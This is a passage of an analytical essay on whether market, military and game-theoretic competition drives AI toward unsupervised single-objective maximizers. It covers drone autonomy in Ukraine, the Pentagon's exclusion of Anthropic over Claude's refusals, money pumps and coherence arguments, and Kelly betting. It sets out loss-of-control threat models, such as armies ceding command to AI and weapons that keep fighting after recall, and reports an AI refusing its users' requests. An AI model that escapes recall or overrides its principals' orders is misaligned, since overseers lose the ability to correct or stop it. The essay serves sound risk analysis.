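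Companies copy precautions too. When Anthropic announced its new policy, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first. Imitation can make the industry more or less careful, depending on what the most admired company does, and that company need not be the most profitable.

### Penalties for unreliable AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect markets and regulation to discourage poorly controlled AI. Businesses have little use for a system that makes too many mistakes, and regulators can penalize developers for dangers that customers don't punish. If they are right, developers that rush out unreliable agents should lose ground, which is the opposite of what the race argument predicts.

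Self-driving taxis show how a more cautious company can outlast a rival. In October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another driver had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Waymo, which had been more cautious, kept expanding.

The penalty works only if it is likely enough. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this likelihood in an AI race where customers abandon a developer's products if they find out it is unsafe. Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 million a round. The unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast, and the safe one spends $10 million on precautions. If customers never find out, the unsafe developer earns $60 million and the safe one $30 million. If they do, the unsafe developer earns nothing and the safe one gets the whole market, earning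 $90 million after its costs. The safe developer earns more on average only if the chance of discovery is above 25 percent. If the unsafe developer worked twice as fast, the chance would have to be above 32.5 percent.

Everyone in San Francisco could see a taxi on the street, and the state could take away its permit. But most of the incidents that led to the pauses of 2026 happened during training or testing, when no customer was using the model. Customers can't punish a failure they never hear about, and they have little reason to punish one that harms only strangers. This seriously weakens the case for relying on markets. It weakens the case for regulation less, because a regulator could require developers to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their incidents, but they decided for themselves when to resume.

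Even a perfect penalty for unreliable AI would leave much of the argument about competition unanswered. It would penalize agents that exceed their authority, including any that do so because they pursue an objective too single-mindedly, but not agents that do exactly what their principals ask, however little anyone supervises them.

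## Military competition and autonomous systems

The argument from competition seems to fit armed forces better than companies, because a slow army may lose a war rather than a sale, and no regulator can make the enemy wait. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) presents a strong form of the argument. AI speeds up combat, which leaves commanders less time to understand what is happening, so they hand more decisions to AI and combat speeds up again. Each side would prefer that both automated less, but neither trusts the other to hold back.

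To show how far this could go, they imagine a leader who expects a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI if he makes his weapons more autonomous, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if he doesn't. He may accept the first risk even if it includes human extinction. Suppose that automation lowers the chance of defeat by $a$ and adds a chance $r$ of catastrophe. If defeat costs him $D$ and catastrophe costs $X$, he will automate when

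$$r \times X < a \times D.$$

If automation removed the whole 99 percent risk of defeat, he would go ahead unless catastrophe seemed about ten times as bad as defeat. If it cut the risk only from 60 to 50 percent, he would go ahead only if catastrophe seemed less bad than defeat. The example therefore depends on autonomy being decisive. It also leaves out the enemy's response. If both sides automate and neither gains an edge, their risk of defeat is unchanged, but two independent 10 percent risks now combine into a 19 percent chance of catastrophe.

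Autonomy could be decisive because machines react faster than people, keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, or let an army use more vehicles than it has operators. The evidence for the jamming argument is much better than for the other two.

### Deciding faster than people

A missile that flies 700 meters a second and appears 28 kilometers from a ship will hit it 40 seconds later. If the crew takes 30 seconds to identify the missile and approve a response, the ship's guns have 10 seconds left. Navies have long accepted automatic fire against such missiles. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot, although the crew decides when to switch it on.

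Speed may also matter in air combat. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a series of simulated dogfights in 2020 in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. But the program received exact data on its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to get from its sensors.

Most military decisions are less rushed. If an artillery brigade needs six hours to move, shortening the decision from ten minutes to one second saves under 3 percent of the total time, as Amdahl's law implies.

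Systems that act quickly can also make mistakes quickly. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which identified targets largely automatically, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a "flash war", in which one side's automatic defenses react to a false alarm and the other side's automatically retaliate. They compare it to the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe out a trillion dollars of value in minutes. The market soon recovered, but cities destroyed in a flash war would take far longer to rebuild.

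In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning that American nuclear missiles were on their way, judged it to be false and didn't report it as an attack. An automatic system might have started a nuclear war. Having a person check a warning takes a few minutes and may prevent such a war, so it can be worth keeping this step even under severe time pressure. A government that fears losing its missiles before it can launch them may consider the delay too risky.

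### Losing the radio link

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence that autonomy gives armies an advantage in battle. Most attack drones there need a pilot to watch their video and steer them by radio, and both armies jam the signal. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones often took one or two.

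If each drone has an independent chance $h$ of hitting, the number needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln (1-h)},$$

rounded up. At a success rate of 15 percent, that is 15 drones, and at 75 percent it is 2. The real difference may be greater, since a single jammer can defeat all 15 piloted drones at once.

These success rates come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good results, not from a controlled trial. A drone counted as successful if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Still, even if autonomous navigation only doubled the success rate, it would save an army many drones.

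Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million that it built that year. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military aimed to have AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). By August 2026, many Ukrainian drones had a "target lock", according to *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a summary of a Business Insider report by the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН. A person marks a target for the drone's camera, and software then steers the drone toward it, even if the drone loses its connection to its operator. This also helps when there is no jamming, because one type of drone sometimes loses its satellite connection when it dives steeply.

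The drones have had trouble with harder tasks. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks. It also reports a warning from Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, that the country had less than two years to master AI drone warfare.

Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a thin optical cable behind them. Jammers can't block the signal in the cable, so the pilot stays in control until impact, although the cable can snag and limits the drone's range. Jamming has therefore led to weapons that keep full human control as well as weapons that reduce it.

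### More vehicles than operators

Soldiers can still make the decisions when machines replace them on the battlefield. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled all the machines remotely. Because this kind of fighting needs human operators, an army may run out of them while it still has drones.

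Suppose a drone flies for 20 minutes and needs a person's attention for only 2 of them, to choose its target. One operator can then handle ten drones if their requests are spread out evenly. But if all ten find targets at the same time, the last must wait 18 minutes, and by then its battery is nearly flat. An army that wants to attack with all its drones at the same time therefore has a reason to let them choose their own targets.

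Armies are only beginning to reach that point. CSIS found that swarms of drones that coordinate with one another were still limited to small experiments in early 2025. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said that existing systems had "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or guiding the last part of a flight. According to УНІАН, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment said that every system then on the battlefield still had substantial human involvement.

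Long-range strikes may be further along toward autonomy. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, published in September 2026, one expert says AI is selecting and recognizing targets in practically every video of Ukrainian drones hitting distant Russian supplies. Another expects operators to remain necessary for years. Operators could guide a drone to the right area and let it search there, but a drone that flew 200 kilometers entirely on its own might go wrong and endanger its own side or civilians.

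### American policy and the United Nations talks

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The January 2023 version permits such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than requiring a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most new designs before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. Competition is most likely to create an urgent need in wartime, when the reviews would matter most.

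The Pentagon has also adopted the race argument. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. This shows that officials feel competitive pressure, as Anthropic's revised safety policy showed for the company, but it doesn't show that slower armies lose.

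International rules are unlikely to relieve that pressure soon. Countries are negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 members can block a decision. In September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian resistance had put an agreement in doubt. The United States would largely leave controls to individual countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. On November 21, the members agreed to spend two more years developing a possible accord but did not commit to binding limits, an outcome that the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) calls a "softened agreement".

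Most governments want further regulation of autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had called for the negotiation of an instrument in a General Assembly committee the month before. The group that will work on the accord can still recommend making it binding. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army relied on them. A ban is harder to achieve once armies rely on a weapon, such as one that saves its owner 13 drones out of 15.

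### What armed forces reward

One could describe a drone with a target lock as minimizing its distance to a mark on its camera image during the last kilometer of its flight. But a person assigned the target, the task lasts seconds, and the drone does not pursue the target in any other situation. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they will run on cheap chips. An army has little reason to install a general planner in a weapon it expects to lose on its first flight.

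A commander also needs to be able to change his orders. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer sent to a Philippine island in 1944, kept fighting until his former commander ordered him to stop in 1974. He hadn't believed the leaflets telling him that the war was over. An autonomous weapon with a long-lasting power source could also keep fighting after its owner wants it to stop. The better it works without a radio link, the less its owner can rely on calling it back. This is dangerous even if the weapon has no goal of its own, since it may still be following its last order.

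A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much one large buyer values obedience. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred its products from defense contracts.

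On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic from its supply chain. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Officials feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority concluded Claude's training could constrain the military even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The department therefore objected to the model's behavior as well as the terms of the contract.

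The dissenting judge wrote that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026). A federal judge in California had already struck down a parallel designation in August, finding that the government wanted to make an example of the company. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on November 18 that the government had asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case.

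Politics clearly played a part, so this case alone doesn't show what every army wants. But the Pentagon's stated objection was to an AI that might put its own limits ahead of its user's orders. Such pressure works against AI with its own goals, good or bad. It doesn't make AI safe, because an obedient system will also carry out reckless orders.

The exclusion hasn't driven Anthropic out of business either. The company says it lost billions of dollars in sales, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. The Pentagon contract was worth about 0.25% of that amount.

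### Planning and command

A system that planned a whole campaign would be a better candidate for an optimizer, because it would have to weigh fuel, weather and the enemy's likely responses, and keep pursuing one objective for months through unforeseen situations. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine how armies might come to rely on such systems. In their scenario, officers first use AI as a tool for advice and find that its plans are reliably better than their own. That success, along with fear of a surprise attack, later persuades them to make the AI an agent by giving it control over retaliation.

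Parts of the early stages already exist. CSIS says AI has replaced 99 percent of human labor in some Ukrainian analysis of sound and text for intelligence. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that the system identified targets and said that analysts examined each one independently. If the report is right, Lavender was formally a tool, but the people who approved its suggestions contributed very little to the decisions.

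Adevărul relays a report that American forces also used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Its role isn't publicly known and could have ranged from summarizing documents to helping with plans. The Pentagon's strategy from the same month includes a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. But no army has openly handed a campaign to an AI, so nobody can compare the results with those of an army that people command. The variety condition therefore fails for this version of the argument.

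An army would also have to tell its AI commander what to maximize. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress partly by counting enemy dead, but units inflated their counts and the United States lost the war. An AI that maximized the body count would have pursued the same flawed measure more effectively. Governments also change their aims during a war, and one that wants a cease-fire needs a planner that will stop even when it is winning. The most useful planner might therefore be one that optimizes for whatever objective its government currently sets.

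### States that seldom die

The best-known selection argument about states comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states that protect themselves less effectively than others fail to prosper and expose themselves to danger, so they come to imitate the most successful. They don't need to be rational to do this, just as Friedman's firms didn't need to calculate. But Waltz noted that states die far less often than firms. He thought states, perhaps even Uganda, were more likely to exist in a hundred years than companies such as Ford and IBM.

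Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) treats a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By that definition, 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, 50 of them violently. Violent deaths almost stopped after 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest. Even before then, survival depended heavily on location, because states lying between two rivals were especially likely to die. Poland disappeared in 1939 after Germany and the Soviet Union invaded from opposite sides, and its location mattered more than the quality of its decisions.

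Elimination among states is therefore too rare to show which methods of command work best, and states are sometimes eliminated for reasons unrelated to their methods. If one state a decade were eliminated because it neglected AI, the other 190 or so would have plenty of time to copy whatever seemed to have defeated it.

Selection is much faster inside an army at war. Ukrainian drone units earn points for hits they can prove on video and can spend them on more drones. This comes close to the growth condition, since successful units receive the means to expand. But the government sets the points for each kind of hit, so the scheme favors what the government chooses to reward. It can help spread drones that finish an attack without a pilot, but it gives no advantage to drones that pursue anything beyond their assigned target.

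Which weapon is best also changes quickly. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, though encryption slows the copying of its software. Target-recognition models need a constant supply of new data because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. A particular model may not stay best long enough to spread through an army. The ability to keep flying after losing the signal has stayed useful for longer because both sides have kept jamming.

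Armies at peace can't test their methods in combat, so they rely on budgets, exercises and reports from wars fought by others, all of which can favor the wrong methods. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, the retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sent his orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance. His missiles and small boats sank 16 American warships. The organizers restored the ships and restarted the game under tighter rules, and the American side won. An AI commander trained on the second game would have learned to fight an enemy who follows the organizers' rules.

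## Whether rivals punish inconsistent agents

An agent that acts without supervision may still follow a separate rule for each kind of task, with no single objective behind them all. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known reason to expect more unity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will come to express their goals as a utility function, which scores every outcome by how desirable it is. He added competition to the argument in *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), where he wrote that military and economic pressures drive the development of autonomous systems and that their designers will want them to act approximately rationally.

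"Rationally" here means maximizing expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

*Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) uses Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, as its main example. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while many of the rockets cost a few hundred dollars and would land harmlessly in a field. The software therefore has to weigh the expected damage against the cost of preventing it.

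Suppose a missile defense system fires at a rocket that threatens $50,000 of damage near one town but ignores a rocket that threatens $300,000 near another. If interceptors always succeed, firing at the second rocket instead of the first would prevent $250,000 more damage without using any more missiles. The designers therefore have a good reason to remove this inconsistency even if no enemy ever notices it.

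### The money pump

A rival can also make an otherwise harmless inconsistency harmful. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could keep driving in circles, using up time and fuel, and never be satisfied.

Circular preferences can come from a rule that looks sensible. Suppose an AI agent rents web hosting for a firm. It compares any two plans on speed, storage and reliability, and prefers the one that wins on two of the three. Three plans rank as follows:

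| Plan | Speed | Storage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

An agent might prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with A, a broker can offer to replace A with C for $1, then C with B for $1, and then B with A for $1. The agent accepts every offer because it prefers each new plan to the one it holds. It ends up with plan A again, $3 poorer, and the broker can start over.

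Economists and philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function over the three plans can describe the agent's preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. Omohundro concluded that rivals who look for such weaknesses push agents toward rational behavior, in both markets and biological evolution.

The pump works only if

- a rival knows about the inconsistency,
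- the agent keeps trading,
- each trade costs the rival less than it brings in, and
- the losses are large enough to matter to the agent's owner.

Suppose the broker keeps 20 cents of each dollar after expenses, or 60 cents a round, and that discovering the agent's weakness costs $30,000. The broker then needs 50,000 rounds to break even. The agent's owner will probably notice long before that. But if a million firms use copies of the same agent, the broker can break even by trading a single round with each of 50,000 firms, and each loses only $3. Widely used AI agents may therefore be more tempting targets than people, whose weaknesses vary from person to person.

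Losses this small would hardly affect which firms survive. If a firm worth $1 million loses $300 a year to such brokers, it grows about 0.03 percentage points more slowly than a consistent rival. A rival that began with 1 percent of the industry would need more than 15,000 years to reach half of it. Selection among firms could eliminate inconsistent ones only if the losses were much larger, although an owner who notices even a small loss may fix the problem right away.

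### Cheap ways to stop the pump

The agent's owner can limit these losses without giving it a utility function. Suppose the agent keeps its circular preferences but refuses to return to any plan it has given up. It trades A for C and C for B as before, but refuses when the broker offers A again. It has paid $2 and keeps plan B, and the broker can't get any more money from it with these three plans. With ten plans, it could lose at most $9.

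The rule limits the agent's losses, but the agent has still paid $2 to end up with a plan it likes less than the one it started with. An agent that foresaw all three offers could do better by refusing the first and keeping A without paying anything. A spending limit on switching would also work, as would requiring a person to approve a third switch in the same month.

These measures keep the agent's circular preferences from becoming expensive for its owner, but they don't change those preferences or turn the agent into a maximizer of one objective over hosting plans. When it holds B, whether it will pay for A depends on whether it has had A before.

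### What perfect consistency would cost

The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in 2023 that the exploitation argument fails. He pointed out that an agent gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody will ever offer it. A consistent utility function also does not protect it against most of the ways people exploit one another. Swindlers lie, and a perfectly consistent agent will still pay a false invoice that it believes is real. Skilled investors profit from knowing more than the person on the other side of the trade.

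Consistency also uses up resources that could have made the agent better at something else, such as spotting false invoices. Full maximization is impossible in most environments. Omohundro himself gives the number of steps in a straightforward calculation of the best action as roughly

$$N \times S^N \times A^N,$$

where $N$ is the number of moments at which the system acts, $S$ the number of things it might observe each time, and $A$ the number of actions open to it. With ten possible observations, ten actions and 20 moments, that comes to $2 \times 10^{41}$ steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about six quadrillion years.

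Omohundro answers that systems will approximate the best action as well as their computers allow. He says that as they get more computing power, they will progress from fixed responses to learning, then to deliberation, and eventually toward full rationality. Bales accepts much of this, and thinks the threat of exploitation probably does push AI closer to maximizing, especially in situations that come up often and where exploitation is a serious danger. How an AI will behave in other situations remains in dispute.

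Omohundro also acknowledges that rivals put pressure only on behavior they are currently exploiting. He expects a self-improving AI to go further by inspecting its own design and removing every weakness it has the resources to remove, including those no rival has found. This part of his argument doesn't depend on competition. It may show how an AI that is free to rewrite itself would organize its goal, but it assumes the AI already has one. In his talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish a goal.

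Even a system with goals might decide against the change. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, observes that a maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An AI that doesn't fully understand its own values could permanently lose some of them by writing down an incomplete list. Similarly, if the hosting agent's owner replaces its rule with a single score and forgets to include customer support, the agent will give up all support for a slightly faster server.

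Bales's last objection, which Karnofsky also raised, is that any behavior maximizes some utility function. The hosting agent could be described as assigning a high score to "plan C after plan A," a higher one to "plan B after plan C," and so on through the cycle. It then counts as a maximizer that values switching plans, even though it loses $3 a round. Calling an AI a maximizer is informative only if we limit the utility functions it might have, for instance to simple ones that don't depend on the order of events. Setting those limits requires knowledge about the AI, which the exploitation argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

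### Agents that can't compare everything

Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, objects to a different step. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that an agent can avoid exploitation even if it has no preference at all between some options. The mathematical result behind Omohundro's argument, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's preferences match those of an expected-utility maximizer exactly when they satisfy four conditions. The result does not involve exploitation. One of the conditions, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

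An agent that is exactly indifferent between two options will choose one of them once a dollar is added to it. In Thornley's example of a preference gap, by contrast, a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar bill. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, consider such gaps ubiquitous in ordinary life.

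A person with gaps in her preferences can avoid exploitation by never settling for anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Suppose she owns the egg and a dollar. She might trade both for the album, since she doesn't prefer either side of the trade. Without the rule, she might then trade the album for the egg alone and lose a dollar for nothing. Under the rule, she refuses the second trade because she has already given up the egg with the dollar. Keeping the album violates none of her preferences, since she never preferred the egg alone to the album.

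Thornley shows that the rule protects such agents against every pump of this kind. He assumes that they know which trades are coming, can reason backward from the later ones, and have no circular preferences, so his proof doesn't cover the hosting agent. One commenter offered a short proof that an agent has no circular preferences if it puts a price on every swap and can't be pumped. Thornley accepted the proof, but having no circular preferences is much weaker than maximizing expected utility.

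The most serious reply, *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better, even by its own standards, by committing to fill them. In its example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and switch toppings only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John likes anchovy least, so he vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, while David likes it most, so he vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

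Suppose that over 100 dinners they would have had mushroom 40 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 30 times. They agree to give up each veto just often enough to turn ten mushroom dinners into anchovy and ten anchovy dinners into pepperoni. They now have pepperoni 40 times and the other two 30 times each, which leaves both better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the pair will keep making such bargains until one ranking of the toppings describes their joint choices.

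In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley answers that the gain comes from looking ahead. If the friends could see that a switch to anchovy would lead to a switch to pepperoni, they could accept both together without ranking anchovy against anything. Otherwise, they would never know what they had missed, so they would have no reason to change. He concedes that a far-sighted designer might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences.

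This concession matters to the argument from competition because a company can study thousands of its agent's trades and see what the agent missed. But complete preferences won't always help. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B. Half its customers will later offer an improved A only if it chose B, and the other half will offer an improved B only if it chose A. Whichever it chooses, it has a 50 percent chance of missing an improved version of that option. If 60 percent of customers make the first kind of offer, a designer can cut that chance to 40 percent by making the agent always choose B. To do better, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight wouldn't need complete preferences to avoid these misses.

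Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends Thornley's defense to uncertain situations. He proves that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, provided it chooses among whole plans and drops any that another available plan beats. He illustrates the result with a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it walks toward the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but either plan was acceptable when it set out. One reader objected that such an agent fills in all its preferences at the first step. An observer couldn't tell the difference from one mule's walk, but could by watching many mules set out, because some would head for the water.

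So an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. A designer may still prefer an agent that does maximize it, because a single score for each option is easier to program and check than a rule that depends on everything the agent has turned down. That convenience would matter to a monopolist too, so it doesn't depend on competition.

### Inconsistent people and firms

Many companies operate for decades with decision procedures that can produce circular preferences. Bales gives the example of boards of directors that decide by majority vote. If three directors rank three projects the way the criteria rank the hosting plans, the board will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Democracies can have the same problem when one government reverses another's choices. Competition hasn't eliminated voting in companies or countries, presumably because the inconsistency seldom does much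 harm or because voting has other advantages.

People can become more consistent when someone exploits their inconsistency. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose a man prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. An experimenter can sell him the long shot for $5, exchange it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for $4, leaving him with neither bet and a dollar poorer. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put people through trades like these, in an experiment published in 1990, the inconsistency largely disappeared after a few rounds.

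This supports Omohundro's mechanism where all its requirements are met. The experimenters knew the weakness, repeated the trades and made the losses easy to see. People outside the laboratory keep the same inconsistency because hardly anyone is in a position to exploit it this way. But Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren reported in 2003 that people who had faced such trades in one setting also became more consistent in another where nobody exploited them. An AI agent trained against exploiters might likewise become more consistent in settings where nobody exploits it.

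### Where consistency pays

Consistency gives an agent a competitive advantage when inconsistency would hurt it in situations it encounters. A trading agent that prices the same bond differently in two markets will quickly lose money to a rival who buys in one and sells in the other. A customer-service agent that refunds one late parcel but not another may annoy people, but nobody can trade on the difference. A firm could fix only the trading agent and still run both profitably for years.

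The trading agent would end up with consistent prices for bonds, but its work would not settle how it weighs a bond against a hospital bed or against its own shutdown, because no customer offers it those trades. Suppose an AI might have to compare 20 kinds of outcome, which makes 190 possible pairs. If it does four jobs that each involve five kinds of outcome, with no overlap, rivals can test only 10 pairs in each job, or 40 in all. They put no pressure on the other 150, so the agent can behave like a maximizer in each job without having one objective across all of them.

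An agent with a broader job would make more trade-offs that could contradict each other. An agent that ran an entire company, for example, would have to weigh wages against advertising, and both against legal risk, and its owner would lose money if those trade-offs were inconsistent. The pressure toward a single objective should therefore grow as people give one agent a wider range of decisions. Even then, consistency alone wouldn't determine the objective. An agent that cares most about carrying out its principal's latest instructions can be perfectly consistent, and so can one that cares only about accumulating money.

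## Which goals survive competition for wealth

Even when every agent in a market maximizes something, an agent whose only goal is to increase its wealth can be the first to lose it.

Suppose several agents can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A dollar staked on heads either doubles or disappears. An agent that maximizes its expected wealth stakes everything on heads each time, because every dollar it stakes becomes $1.20 on average. After 20 bets, its expected wealth is about 38 times what it started with ($1.2^{20}$). But a single loss ruins it, and its chance of winning 20 times in a row is $0.6^{20}$, about 4 in 100,000. The high average comes entirely from those few cases, in which the agent has about a million times its original wealth.

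An agent can instead stake a fixed fraction $f$ of its wealth. Each win then multiplies its wealth by $1+f$ and each loss by $1-f$. Over many bets, about 60 percent will be wins, so the long-run growth rate per bet is

$$g(f) = 0.6\,\ln(1+f) + 0.4\,\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest at $f = 0.2$.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
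| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

The agent that stakes half its wealth slowly goes broke even though every bet is in its favor. One win and one loss leave it with 1.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent, of what it had before.

Staking 20 percent follows the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. The rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, a measure that counts every doubling as equally good and ruin as infinitely bad. So the agent that stakes 20 percent and the one that stakes everything are both maximizers, but they maximize different things, and neither is making a mistake by its own standards.

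Any finite group of reckless agents eventually loses everything, but a lucky few can keep the group rich for a while. If a million of them each bet on a separate coin, about 37 will survive 20 bets, and together they will probably own far more than a million cautious agents. DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued along these lines in 1991 that a lucky few could keep overconfident traders in the market. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reply that the argument needs an infinite supply of traders. With a million reckless agents, the expected number left falls below one after 28 bets.

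### Accurate beliefs and patience

In a real market, the odds depend on what everyone else bets. Suppose all agents save the same share of their wealth, and each divides its savings between a claim that pays if the coin lands heads and one that pays if it lands tails. The agents that maximize the expected logarithm of next period's wealth will eventually own everything. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, credits this result to a 1992 paper by Blume and Easley. The winning rule is to put 60 cents of every dollar saved on heads and 40 on tails, whatever the prices. At even odds, this is the same as staking 20 percent on heads, because the 40 cents on tails cancels 40 of the cents on heads.

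Sandroni adds that if no agent follows this rule, the richest agents may not be those with the most accurate predictions. For example, suppose two agents bet on the coin at even odds and both maximize the expected square root of their wealth, which leads them to stake more than they would under the Kelly rule. One correctly believes that heads has a 60 percent chance, so it stakes 38 percent of its wealth, which grows about 0.1 percent a bet. The other wrongly believes the chance is 55 percent, so it stakes 20 percent and its wealth grows 2 percent a bet, because underestimating the chance of heads offsets its tendency to stake too much.

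Consistency doesn't protect an agent's wealth either. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), some rational investors can lose everything to investors whose rules no rational agent would choose. Once followers of the Kelly rule set the prices, though, they are hard to displace. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a finding that their wealth then grows faster than that of investors using any other rule.

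These results take each agent's savings rate as given. In later models by Sandroni and in Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), agents also choose how much to save. They maximize the value of everything they will ever consume, with less weight on later consumption. The 2006 result depends on three main assumptions. Agents can trade claims on every possible event (complete markets), total resources stay within fixed limits, and an agent whose consumption approaches zero would give up almost anything for a little more. The third assumption rules out agents that stake everything.

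Under these assumptions, attitudes toward risk no longer affect who survives. If the same random event repeats independently each period, as with the coin, agent $i$ has a survival index

$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_{ik}}.$$

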